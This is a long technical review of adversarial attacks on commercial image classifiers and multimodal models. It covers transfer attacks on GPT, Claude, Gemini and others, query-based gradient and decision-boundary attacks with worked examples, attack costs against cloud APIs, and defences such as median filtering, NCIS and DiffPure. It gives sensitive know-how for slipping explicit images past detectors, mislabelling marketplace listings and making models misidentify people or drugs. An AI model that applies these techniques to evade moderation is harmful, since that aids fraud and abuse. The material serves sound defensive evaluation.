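*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) tested a new untargeted attack on Baidu's image recognition service, which distinguishes over 100,000 categories. The test used a single public surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and 60 photographs. The new method beat the competing methods by at least 5 percentage points, whether success meant a wrong top label or the absence of the correct label from the top five. Five points is only three of the 60 photographs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The test does show that researchers could still fool a current commercial classifier using a surrogate about ten years old.

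Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested two commercial detectors of explicit images, NSFW Check and Nyckel. They took ten explicit photographs that the detectors had flagged with average confidence above 98% and made ten altered versions of each. Neither detector flagged any of the 100 altered images. Both classified them as neutral with average confidence above 90%, so a rule that sends low-confidence results to a moderator would probably have missed most of them. The sample is narrow because all 100 images came from ten photographs, and neither detector belongs to a major cloud provider.

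### Transfer to multimodal models

Zhang and colleagues aimed most of their attacks at six production multimodal models: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They deliberately used techniques already known for years, to find out what an attacker could do without inventing new ones. The perturbation budget was usually 8/255.

In their most systematic test, they took portraits of ten public figures and made nine altered versions of each, one to resemble each of the other people to the surrogates. They asked four of the models to name the person in each of the 90 images, leaving out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because those two declined to identify people.

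| Model | Did not name the real person | Named the intended wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% combines different tasks, so it is not a ranking of models from safest to weakest. The 22% is Gemini's rate in the portrait test, while 100% is the rate at which one image generator accepted a batch of 50 altered explicit pictures for editing.

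One of the smaller experiments by Zhang and colleagues is close to the marketplace case. All the models they tested recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one. After the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch so that it resembled a Rolex to the surrogates, all the models recommended the cheaper watch. The attack also worked on search engines. A Google search with an altered photograph of Donald Trump returned results about Elon Musk.

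Later work in 2026 used larger samples and stronger methods. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target pictures and allowed changes of up to 16/255. The success rate of its targeted attack on six commercial models ranged from 67.2% for GPT-5.4 to 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026 the team added five newer models, with rates of 55.7% to 61.4% for three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Nie and colleagues averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models with only three CLIP surrogates.

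These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. Jia and colleagues had each model describe both the altered picture and the target picture, then had GPT-4o rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The threshold for success was 0.5, which roughly means that the descriptions share a main subject. Accidental matches must be rare under this rule, because an older attack scored only 0.1% on the same pairs. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, with the threshold at 0.9, another recent attack succeeded on commercial models only about 3% to 15% of the time. The attacks can usually replace the subject of a picture but seldom reproduce the target's details, though replacing the subject is enough for a seller who wants a bicycle filed under motorcycles.

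Newer models are more resistant to older attacks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported that their method, M-Attack, had a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Jia and colleagues ran M-Attack on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it succeeded for 21.9% and 28.5% of pairs. The two groups may have scored success differently, but the drop is large. Jia and colleagues' own attack succeeded for 67.2% and 69.6% of pairs on the same two models. A newer version of a model is also not always more resistant than the last. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded for 69.2% of attempts on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. A customer who tests a multimodal model only with an older attack may greatly overestimate its safety.

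Nie and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort did not reliably defend against their attack and could strengthen its effect. At the 0.9 threshold, the other attack's success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 was 12.1% in standard mode and 15.0% in thinking mode. These results would be expected if the error arises in the image encoder, because the model would then be reasoning from a wrong representation of the image.

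Attackers may not need to compute a new change for every photograph. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) extends targeted transfer to universal attacks, in which a single pattern is meant to work on many pictures, and reports strong results on commercial models. However, a pattern that recurs across uploads might be easier to recognise.

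### Where transfer fails

Forcing a chosen answer is still much harder than causing any wrong one. In the portrait test, Gemini failed to name the real person in 84% of the images but named the attacker's chosen person in only 22%. This difference matters more for fraud that depends on one particular label than for moderation, where the attacker may only need the service to miss something.

Attacks also transfer less well between models that differ in design or training. In laboratory tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, images optimised on a convolutional surrogate fooled other ordinary convolutional networks 88% to 95% of the time. The rate fell to between 57% and 59% on two vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, and to between 51% and 76% on networks that had undergone adversarial training. A provider could use either fact when designing a service, but a customer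 can't, and an attacker can respond by choosing surrogates closer to the likely target.

Prominent text is a more practical obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, apparently because the models read the words beside it. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. At that strength, five of the six models described an acne drug that causes birth defects as safe in pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. Text therefore makes attacks harder, which would help a marketplace mostly on listings whose photographs show packaging or large brand names.

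Some models resist particular attacks better than others, but none leads consistently, so choosing a provider by its result in one test would be unwise. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of historical events to match the phrase "fake news" and asked each model whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, the lowest rate of the six models tested, while Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview did so every time. But in tests by Jia and colleagues, the later Claude Opus 4.8 was the easiest of the six commercial models to fool.

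The changes are also somewhat visible, especially at high resolution. In the portrait test, targeted success was close to zero with a budget of 4/255 and well above the rates in the table with 16/255. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong transfer needs fairly large patterns. One exception was a change of only 4/255 to a picture of an Apple Watch, which made most models recommend a competing watch. When the researchers showed models an original and its altered version side by side, the models identified them as different people. Asked which picture had been manipulated, they all picked the altered one by its visible noise. A marketplace normally has only the altered version, so it can't make this comparison, but the result suggests that the changes leave detectable traces.

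These rates describe single attempts. An attacker with a practice account can prepare several versions of an image and upload only one that works. If each version independently had a 22% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 71% of the time. The true figure may be lower because versions of the same photograph are not independent. Even so, the reported averages understate what a patient attacker can achieve.

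### Whether a multimodal replacement removes the weakness

Replacing a dedicated classifier with a multimodal model does not remove the weakness. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the 100 altered explicit images. The two dedicated detectors missed all of them. Three multimodal image generators, which had refused to edit any of the ten originals, agreed to edit 82%, 92% and 94% of the altered versions. The multimodal models did slightly better, but the margin is too small for customers to rely on, and agreeing to edit an image is a different task from labelling it.

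It is unclear whether multimodal models are more vulnerable than the services they replace. Targeted success rates above 55% in 2026 are far higher than the 3% to 10% that Mao and colleagues measured in 2022, but the attacks, budgets and scoring all changed in between. There is also little recent evidence on dedicated services, and the major providers' current label models might do just as badly against the newest attacks.

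A multimodal model does have some advantages for the customer. It copes better with random noise, often reads text in the image, and can describe the image. Zhang and colleagues found that longer answers sometimes exposed the attack. When Grok recommended a worn-out, unbranded pair of shoes, for example, it praised their "Air Jordan styling". A marketplace could ask the model for a description as well as a category, compare the description with the seller's text, and send contradictions to a moderator. This would catch careless attackers more often than those who write a listing to match the false description.

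The choice of replacement also affects how much work an attacker has to do. The GPT models that Microsoft suggests have hidden weights, so an attacker must rely on transfer or on the model's answers. Microsoft also suggests SigLIP, which has public weights and is a CLIP-style model, like the surrogates in most of the 2026 attacks. If a marketplace uses the published version unchanged, an attacker can optimise an image directly on the same model and does not need transfer. If the marketplace fine-tunes the model, the public version would probably still be an excellent surrogate. Public weights also allow the customer to use adversarial training, if it has the staff and computing power.

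## Attacks that learn from the service's answers

A transfer attack allows one attempt per picture, without feedback from the service. In a query attack, the attacker submits an altered photograph, reads the service's answer, changes the photograph a little and submits it again. This needs no surrogate model, so it can work on a service whose model is unlike any public one. The attacker also knows when to stop, because the last answer shows whether the picture works. The drawback is the number of calls, which ranges in published figures from fewer than 20 per image to several million. Most of that range depends on whether the service returns scores and whether the attacker needs one particular wrong label.

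### Measuring a gradient from scores

An attacker who can't see inside a model can still estimate its gradient from the scores it returns. The simplest way is to raise one colour value slightly, lower it slightly, compare the two scores, and repeat this for every value in the image. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so each full estimate takes 536,406 calls, and the attacker needs a new one after every step of the attack.

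Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once. They added a faint random pattern to the image, subtracted the same pattern from another copy, and compared the scores of the two copies. Repeating this with several patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)] / (2σ) × uᵢ

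Here s is the score of the label the attacker is interested in, x is the image, uᵢ is one of n random patterns, and σ is the strength of the change. Each pattern takes two calls.

Suppose a photograph has only two pixels and a "bicycle" score of 0.800. With σ set to 2 levels, the attacker tries one pattern that changes both pixels in the same direction, (1, 1), and one that changes them in opposite directions, (1, −1).

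| Change to the two pixels | "Bicycle" score |
|---|---|
| +2, +2 | 0.804 |
| −2, −2 | 0.796 |
| +2, −2 | 0.812 |
| −2, +2 | 0.788 |

The scores for the first pattern differ by 0.008. Dividing by 2σ, which is 4, gives 0.002, and multiplying by the pattern gives (0.002, 0.002). The same calculation for the second pattern, whose scores differ by 0.024, gives (0.006, −0.006). The average of the two results is (0.004, −0.002), so brightening the first pixel by one level raises the score by 0.004, and brightening the second lowers it by 0.002. To lower the bicycle score, the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second.

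For two pixels this saves nothing, since changing one pixel at a time would also take four calls. For a real photograph, though, Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 altered copies per estimate. The estimate only roughly matches the true gradient, but it is good enough for a small step, after which the attacker measures again. They tested the method with 1,000 photographs on InceptionV3, a public network that they queried as if it were hidden. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 levels out of 255, they made the network give a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.2% of the photographs. The median attack took 11,550 calls, or about 230 rounds of 50.

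### The skiers that Google labelled "dog"

Google's service was harder to attack than InceptionV3. It returned scores for at most ten labels, Google did not publish a list of the possible labels, and the scores did not behave like probabilities. The last difference matters least, because the estimator only needs a score that changes with the image. The ten-label limit is a bigger obstacle. The results for a photograph of skiers do not include "dog", so an attacker who wants that label has no score to increase.

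Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a photograph that Google already labelled "dog". They moved it in small steps towards the photograph of the skiers, keeping "dog" in the list throughout. Between steps they estimated the gradient of the "dog" score and used it to push the score back up. The final picture looked like the skiers, and no colour value differed from the skiers photograph by more than 0.1. Google's demonstration page labelled it "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%.

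This was the first targeted attack on Google's service, but the paper shows only one successful picture and does not give the number of calls. The attack's budget was also twice that of the laboratory test. The result shows that incomplete, uncalibrated scores were enough for a targeted attack in 2018, but not how often the attack would have worked. The nearest measurement comes from a test on InceptionV3 in which the researchers hid everything except the top label and its score. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 photographs, with a median of 49,624 calls.

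Even for the skiers' picture, Google's list still included the correct labels "snow", "arctic", "winter" and "ice", although "skiing" had gone. A customer searching for winter scenes would still have found the picture, but a filter that blocks pictures of animals would have blocked it by mistake.

The extra calls make attacks more reliable. According to Ilyas and colleagues, only 18% of the targeted images in the 2017 transfer attack on Clarifai produced the intended result.

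### Finding the boundary with labels alone

Some applications show labels without scores, and the marketplace may show a seller only the category of the listing. Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute score by adding slight random noise to a picture many times and counting how often the target label survived. The label survives more often when the picture is well inside the "dog" region than when it is near the edge. The attack worked on 90% of 100 photographs, but took a median of 2.7 million calls.

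Newer label-only attacks search for the edge directly. All the pictures that a model labels "bicycle" form a region, and researchers call its edge the decision boundary. The attacker picks a pattern d that brightens some values and darkens others, and asks how strong it must be before the label changes:

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which the label of x + r·d is not "bicycle"

The attacker can find this strength by repeated halving. If the service labels the picture a bicycle at strength 0 but not at 64 levels, the attacker tries 32, then 16 or 48 depending on the answer. Six calls narrow the range to a single level.

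The two-pixel photograph shows how the attacker then improves the pattern. Suppose the service drops the label "bicycle" once that label's score has fallen by 0.06, but shows the attacker no scores. Darkening both pixels lowers the score by only 0.002 per level, because the two effects partly cancel, so the label changes at 30 levels. The attacker now flips the second pixel's sign and tries the new pattern at 29 levels. The label is wrong, so the new pattern needs at most 29 levels. Repeatedly halving the search range shows that it works from 10 levels, which is within a budget of 13. The attacker has found the same direction as the gradient estimate without seeing a score.

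If the boundary is roughly flat near the photograph, a simple rule connects the two methods:

r = R / cos θ

R is the straight-line distance from the photograph to the nearest point on the boundary, θ is the angle between the attacker's pattern and that shortest route, and r is the distance to the boundary along the pattern. The cosines for the two patterns above are about 0.32 and 0.95, so the second reaches the boundary in a third of the distance. A random pattern over 150,528 values is almost always nearly perpendicular to the shortest route, so the choice of starting pattern matters a great deal.

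With a full photograph, the attacker flips blocks of values, keeps the flips that shorten the distance, and moves on to smaller blocks. The final pattern need not match the gradient everywhere. Earlier research found that matching the gradient's sign for the most influential 20% to 30% of values was enough for success rates above 70%.

Attacks of this kind still get less information than attacks that see scores, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) describes them as generally less efficient. But the number of calls they need has fallen substantially for attackers who will accept any wrong label.

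### Twenty calls against four services

Liu, Zhang and colleagues improved both the first pattern and the order of the flips in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). They make the first pattern without any calls to the service, basing it on the photograph's own mix of coarse and fine detail, because networks tend to be most sensitive where photographs vary most. On ResNet-50, a public network, random noise had to reach an average of 93 levels to change the label, while their pattern needed 20. The budget was 13 levels, so their search started much closer to it.

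Using only the top label, they then attacked the live labelling services of Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, a smaller image recognition company. For comparison, they ran ADBA, the best earlier attack of this type.

| Service | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | New attack, ε = 0.05 | New attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83%, 105 calls | 100%, 20 calls | 100%, 16 calls |
| Google | 53%, 28 calls | 100%, 19 calls | 100%, 16 calls |
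| Tencent | 33%, 26 calls | 75%, 20 calls | 97%, 16 calls |
| Baidu | 65%, 26 calls | 90%, 20 calls | 99%, 16 calls |

The call counts are averages over successful attacks only, so they exclude calls made in failed attacks. This doesn't affect the 100% results, but it makes the attack on Tencent, which failed on a quarter of the photographs, look more efficient than it was.

Liu and colleagues do not state how many photographs they sent to each service. Their laboratory tests used 200, so the rates there often end in half a percentage point. The rates for the commercial services are all whole numbers, which could mean that each service received 100 photographs or that the rates were rounded. If each service received 100, the margin of error on Tencent's 75% is about 9 percentage points either way.

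They also leave out the maximum number of calls per photograph, which affects the comparison with ADBA. On ResNet-50, ADBA's successful attacks averaged 32 calls when the limit was 50, and 163 when it was 1,000. Its averages of 26 to 28 on Google, Tencent and Baidu suggest a limit of around 50, and its 105 on Imagga suggests a higher one. ADBA would probably have beaten 53% on Google with more calls, since its success on ResNet-50 rose from 22.5% within 50 calls to 93.5% within 1,000. The new attack is faster, but the table is weaker evidence of which photographs it can eventually get misclassified.

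The commercial services did much worse than the research models. Within 50 calls, the same version of the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of photographs, a vision transformer on 30%, and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, on 18.5%. Google's current service is unlikely to be much weaker than ResNet-50, which dates from 2015, so the scoring is a likelier explanation for the gap. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, whereas a commercial service may have many thousands of overlapping labels, two of which can be nearly tied for first place. A small change to the photograph may then move "wheel" above "bicycle", which counts as a successful attack if only the first label matters.

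The results also depend on how the researchers decided which label was correct. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested four Chinese services and found that Tencent labelled only 47.0% of unaltered images correctly and Baidu 48.5%. If ADBA had been scored the same way, more than half of the photographs sent to Tencent would have counted as successes without any attack, yet its success rate there was only 33%. Liu and colleagues more likely used photographs that each service had labelled correctly, or treated its first answer as the correct one. The second method would count a harmless swap between two accurate labels as a success.

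These swaps are real errors for a marketplace that files listings by the first label alone, and the figures apply fairly directly to it. They are much less informative about a marketplace that looks for a forbidden label anywhere in the list.

The laboratory tests also show what can slow the attack. Within 1,000 calls at ε = 0.05, it fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% of photographs but an adversarially trained network on only 48.5%. It fooled a CLIP model used as a classifier on 78.5% of a different set of photographs, so a customer who switches to a model of that type should expect to delay the attack but not prevent it. When the change was instead held to an ℓ2 limit of 5, the success rate on ResNet-50 within 1,000 calls was 44.5%. That limit is about a quarter of the ℓ2 size of changing every value by 0.05.

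### Pixels that no outsider can reach

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) argued in *Distributed Black-box Attack* that researchers were greatly overestimating how well query attacks work. Laboratory studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but many gave the attacker access that no outsider has. Some altered the image after it had been shrunk to the model's input size, so their changes fell on exactly the pixels the model would read. Some changed raw pixels and skipped the file encoding, which can erase part of a faint pattern. One well-known attack even sent pixel values below 0 or above 255, which a cloud service would reject.

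Shrinking matters most for large photographs. In the simplest form of bilinear scaling, software calculates each new pixel from only the four nearest old ones. Reducing a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 by 224 pixels this way uses at most 200,704 of its pixels, fewer than 2%. Changing any other pixel has no effect on the answer, so an attacker who tries pixels at random wastes nearly every call. Gradient estimates are also less accurate, because most of each random pattern never reaches the model.

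Wu and colleagues tested three older attacks on 1,000 images, with ε at 0.05 and at most 1,000 calls per image. Square Attack, which tries coloured squares in random places, and Bandits, which estimates gradients, succeeded significantly less often through a service interface than on a local model. SimBA, which changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time, succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting, which is too few to show whether the service interface made it less effective.

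These attacks targeted DeepAPI, the researchers' own stand-in for a commercial service, although the paper describes them as attacks on cloud APIs. DeepAPI ran on Microsoft's cloud, with a choice of three public networks behind it. The researchers queried Google and Imagga only to time their responses. The experiment is good evidence that encoding and resizing can weaken an attack, but it does not show how well Google or any other provider resists one.

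The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both used the same perturbation budget, and Wu and colleagues allowed far more calls than Liu and colleagues needed, so neither limit explains the gap. Much of it comes from differences between the attacks. SimBA can alter at most 1,000 values in 1,000 calls, under 1% of the values in even a small photograph, while the new attack changes every value from the first call. The new attack also changes pixels in blocks, and a block several pixels wide probably survives shrinking much better than isolated pixels.

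Image size may account for much of the rest. Liu and colleagues processed their ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. A photograph of 640 by 480 has about six times as many, and one straight from a phone has more than 200 times as many. The attacker can send a small picture, since Amazon accepts anything from 80 pixels a side, and can avoid JPEG's compression losses by sending a PNG, which both Google and Amazon accept. In a practice account, the objections of Wu and colleagues do little to weaken the 2026 result, because the services decoded and resized the images themselves during the test and the attack still succeeded.

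They apply more strongly to a marketplace that crops, shrinks and recompresses uploads before sending them to the classifier. These two papers don't show how often that processing would defeat the attack. Running the new attack on full-size photographs through an application that processes its uploads would show this.

### What the attacker pays

Amazon charges $1 per 1,000 calls for the first million a month, so 20 calls cost 2 cents. The table compares this with the three laboratory attacks by Ilyas and colleagues. The times assume that the attacker makes 1,800 calls a minute, Google's default limit.

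| Attack | Goal | Calls | Cost | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, top label only | any wrong label | about 20 | 2 cents | seconds |
| Ilyas and colleagues, all scores | chosen label | 11,550 | $12 | 6 minutes |
| Ilyas and colleagues, top label and its score | chosen label | 49,624 | $50 | 28 minutes |
| Ilyas and colleagues, top label only | chosen label | 2.7 million | $2,700 | 25 hours |

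The expensive attacks in the table had to force one randomly chosen label out of 1,000, while the cheap one counted any change at the top of the list as a success. The gap between $2,700 and 2 cents therefore doesn't show that the price of the same attack has fallen. Liu and colleagues say that targeted attacks are harder and that the way they build the first pattern may limit how well it can steer a picture towards a particular label. The cost of a targeted query attack on a current service is therefore unknown. Even if the attack on the skiers picture took 100,000 calls, twice the median in the closest laboratory test, it would cost only $100 at today's price.

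The cheaper goal is enough for a seller who only wants the service to miss a prohibited item. A new customer's free credits at Google or Amazon would cover about 10,000 attacks of 20 calls each, or four attacks of 49,624 calls each. Google's free monthly calls alone would cover 50 of the 20-call attacks.

The time an attack took used to deter attackers more than its price. Wu and colleagues found that a cloud service usually took between half a second and two seconds to answer one request, and their experiments on 100 images took 120 hours. Sending many requests at once cut the attack time by a factor of about five. This works well for gradient estimation because the altered copies in one round can be sent without waiting for each other's answers. Google answered one request in 0.45 seconds and 20 simultaneous requests in 1.1 seconds. Imagga took 1.7 seconds for one and 22 seconds for 20,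 so sending them together saved only about a third of the time.

Rate limits can slow attacks that need many calls. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) gives the limit for the free tier of Microsoft's Azure Face service as 20 calls a minute. At that rate, an attack of 49,624 calls would take 41 hours, but an attack of 20 calls would take one minute. Any limit that ordinary customers could tolerate would do little to slow the shorter attack.

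An attacker without a practice account has to test images by uploading them to the marketplace instead of calling the classifier directly. The marketplace pays the provider for every attempt, but 20 attempts add only 2 cents to its bill. The greater risk for the attacker is that monitoring will link some 20 near-identical photographs of the same bicycle.

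## Filtering and cleaning images before the call

Customers can filter each photograph before sending it to the service, to try to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the subject recognisable. The filter runs on the customer's own machines, so it adds nothing to the provider's bill. But a filter strong enough to remove an adversarial pattern usually also removes detail needed to classify the image.

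### What simple filters remove

A median filter replaces each colour value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Suppose noise has turned one pixel in a patch of cat's fur white, so that three adjacent pixels have the values 120, 255 and 121. The filter replaces 255 with 121, which removes the speck. A Gaussian filter instead takes a weighted average in which the nearest pixels count most. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, it changes the white pixel to 188, which dims the speck but doesn't remove it.

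Averaging works better against the faint changes that attackers compute from gradients. Cha, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *NCIS*, measured such changes on 1,000 photographs and found that they average out to roughly zero within a small patch. For example, if three neighbouring values have changed by +8, −8 and +8, a filter with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives an average change of 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. The same filter also blurs real edges, turning a sharp jump from 0 to 100 into a slope of 0, 25, 75 and 100.

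Reducing the number of colour levels can round small changes away. With 16 levels per colour, the permitted values are 17 apart, so a value of 120 becomes 119. If an attacker raises the 120 to 127, it still rounds to 119 and the change disappears. But 128 rounds to 136, so the filter turns a change of 8 into one of 17.

JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds off the fine ones most heavily, so it tends to erase fine-grained changes and keep coarse ones. A random crop removes only the margins, but it shifts the rest of the picture relative to the classifier's grid. This can disrupt a change that depends on exact positions, at the risk of cutting off part of the object.

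Cha and colleagues compared several filters placed in front of ResNet-152, a public network. Their own filter, NCIS, combines Gaussian smoothing with a small trained network that predicts each patch from its surroundings and restores some of the detail lost to smoothing. The network's input excludes the patch it is predicting, so it can't just copy the attacker's changes to that patch. The table gives the share of photographs labelled correctly.

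| Filter | Unaltered photographs | ℓ∞ attack, 16/255 | ℓ2 attack, size 5 | Query attack, 300 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 38.0% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 78.1% | 6.3% | 29.0% | 58.8% |
| 16 colour levels | 76.7% | 6.2% | 41.1% | 62.6% |
| Gaussian smoothing, seven passes | 63.3% | 44.9% | 60.7% | 55.3% |
| NCIS | 68.9% | 48.1% | 64.3% | 58.5% |

The filters that hardly affected ordinary photographs did nothing against the ℓ∞ attack. Smoothing helped a great deal but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 15 points, and NCIS lowered it by 9. The ranking changed for the query attack, Square Attack with a budget of 8/255. Smoothing did no better than JPEG there, because the attack adds coloured squares that shift neighbouring pixels in the same direction, and averaging those pixels does not cancel the change. A customer who chose a filter by its result against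 one kind of attack could easily choose the wrong one for another.

Delay is a minor concern with these filters. For small images, Cha and colleagues report times per image of 0.007 for JPEG, 0.0004 for smoothing and 0.08 for NCIS, presumably in seconds. In timing tests by Wu and colleagues, Google's service took about half a second to answer a single request, so even NCIS would add relatively little to the wait.

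### Filters in front of live services

In the earliest test on a live service, in 2017, Hosseini and colleagues filtered their noisy pictures with a weighted average for impulse noise and a smoothing filter for Gaussian noise. Google then returned most of the original labels. The cleaned gazelle photograph received the same labels as the original, with scores within one percentage point. Google also detected the faces in the example portraits again and read text that noise had hidden. However, the paper gives no success rate, and random specks are unusually easy to remove.

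Goodman and Wei attacked four commercial services but tested their filters only on a local model. They retrained VGG19 to tell apart four animals (tench, goldfish, white shark and cat) and tested it on 200 pictures. A median filter with an 11-pixel window worked best on impulse noise, and a Gaussian filter with a 29-pixel window worked best on Gaussian noise. With their full set of defences, accuracy rose from 50% to 95% under impulse noise and from 60% to 80% under Gaussian noise.

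Those gains don't carry over to a cloud customer, because they include the effect of retraining the model on rotated and grey pictures, and apparently on filtered ones too. The animals in the test were also unusually easy to tell apart. A cat is still distinguishable from a shark after very heavy blurring, but the same blur could make a road bike look like a mountain bike. On blended pictures, accuracy was 25% without defences, the same as guessing among four animals, and 40% with them.

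Cha and colleagues ran a much more useful test, placing filters in front of the live services of Amazon, Microsoft, Clarifai and Google. They built targeted transfer attacks on five public networks, with a budget of 16/255. For each service, they kept 100 photographs on which the attack had replaced all of the service's top five labels. They filtered both the original and the attacked version of each photograph. The table shows how often the service gave the filtered version the same first label as the untouched original. The result for original photographs is before the slash, and the result for attacked ones is after it.

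| Filter | Amazon | Microsoft | Clarifai | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 75% / 4% | 72% / 2% | 79% / 45% | 60% / 4% |
| 16 colour levels | 44% / 8% | 42% / 6% | 69% / 45% | 43% / 7% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 45% / 11% | 53% / 20% | 72% / 55% | 42% / 11% |
| NCIS | 60% / 13% | 78% / 13% | 76% / 55% | 54% / 20% |

No filter restored the first label on more than a fifth of the attacked photographs at any service except Clarifai. More surprisingly, mild JPEG compression, which barely affected ResNet-152, changed Google's first label on 40% of ordinary photographs. Many of these changes were probably swaps between two accurate labels with similar scores, since the test measured agreement with the service's earlier answer, not correctness. Under a looser measure, the original first label only has to appear somewhere in the new top five. By that measure, NCIS kept the label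 on 88% of ordinary photographs at Amazon and restored it on 31% of attacked ones. At Google, the figures were 83% and 37%.

As a rough calculation from these numbers, suppose the marketplace filters every upload with NCIS and uses Amazon's service. By the looser count, the filter loses the label on 12 of every 100 unattacked photographs and recovers it on 31 of every 100 attacked ones. It would recover more labels than it lost only if attacked photographs made up more than about 28% of uploads, or about 75% if only the first label counts. Few marketplaces face attacks on that scale, so it makes more sense to filter a second copy of a risky upload than to replace every original.

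The test was harder for the filters because it left out photographs on which the attack had only partly worked, but easier because the attack was not designed to get past them. The providers have replaced their models since 2021, so a customer would need to repeat the test on its own pictures.

### Purification with diffusion models

Purification goes further than smoothing by using a learned model to redraw the picture. The best-known method, DiffPure, relies on a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from pictures step by step. DiffPure first buries the attacker's changes under fresh random noise:

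noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a starts at 1 and falls with each step of added noise. The diffusion model then works backwards, replacing the noise with the detail most plausible in an ordinary photograph. The attacker's pattern survives if there are too few steps, but too many steps replace real parts of the picture with false detail. Each backward step normally takes a full pass through a large network, so purification needs far more computing than the filters above.

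In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested JPEG compression and DiffPure as defences applied to images before they reached three commercial multimodal models. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, is a targeted transfer attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It succeeds if the model describes the attacker's target picture instead of the original.

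| Filter | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, 25 steps | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, 75 steps | 7% | 6% | 8% |

The unfiltered rates come from a separate test in the same paper, in which Claude used its extended thinking mode, so small differences between the first two rows mean little. JPEG compression clearly failed to stop this attack, while DiffPure with 75 steps almost eliminated it. If Zhao and colleagues used the 1,000-step noise schedule common in diffusion models, 25 steps added noise of about 12 levels, which is less than the attacker's maximum change of 16, and 75 steps added about 31, or about twice that maximum.

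The 7% attack success rate doesn't measure whether GPT-4o described the other 93% correctly. If purification had smeared the bicycle beyond recognition and GPT-4o had called it a sculpture, the attack would still have counted as a failure. Zhao and colleagues say that purification at 75 steps "approaches image regeneration", and they report no accuracy for ordinary photographs after purification. A marketplace would need that figure before using the filter, especially if its buyers care about brand names and other small print, which a diffusion model may redraw wrongly.

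*CoDefend* (2025) also criticises defences built on DiffPure for producing poor-quality images, and proposes a purifier that restores images better, combined with changes to the text prompt. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, notes that no published adaptive attack has broken CoDefend. This may only mean nobody has published a serious attempt. The same survey lists a 2025 attack by Huang and Tang that still worked on research models after DiffPure and JPEG compression.

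Random cropping looks less promising than DiffPure against attacks of this kind. M-Attack-V2 computes its change to the photograph by averaging gradients over many random crops, so that the change works on all of them. A customer's crop would be similar to those crops. This is an inference from the attack's design, as Zhao and colleagues did not test cropping as a defence.

The three models in the filter test are also no longer current. Against newer models without a filter, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of pictures with GPT-6 Astra and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Purification might work just as well with these models, because it changes the picture before it reaches the model, but the paper reports no such test.

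### Copying the service to build a filter

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, designed a defence called DUCD for people who can query a model but not see inside it. The defender sends the model many pictures and trains a local copy to reproduce its answers. To make the copy harder to fool, the defender has it classify many noisy versions of each picture and takes the most common answer. The defender can use the copy in place of the original, or as a filter in front of it that rejects any picture whose noisy versions get answers that disagree too much.

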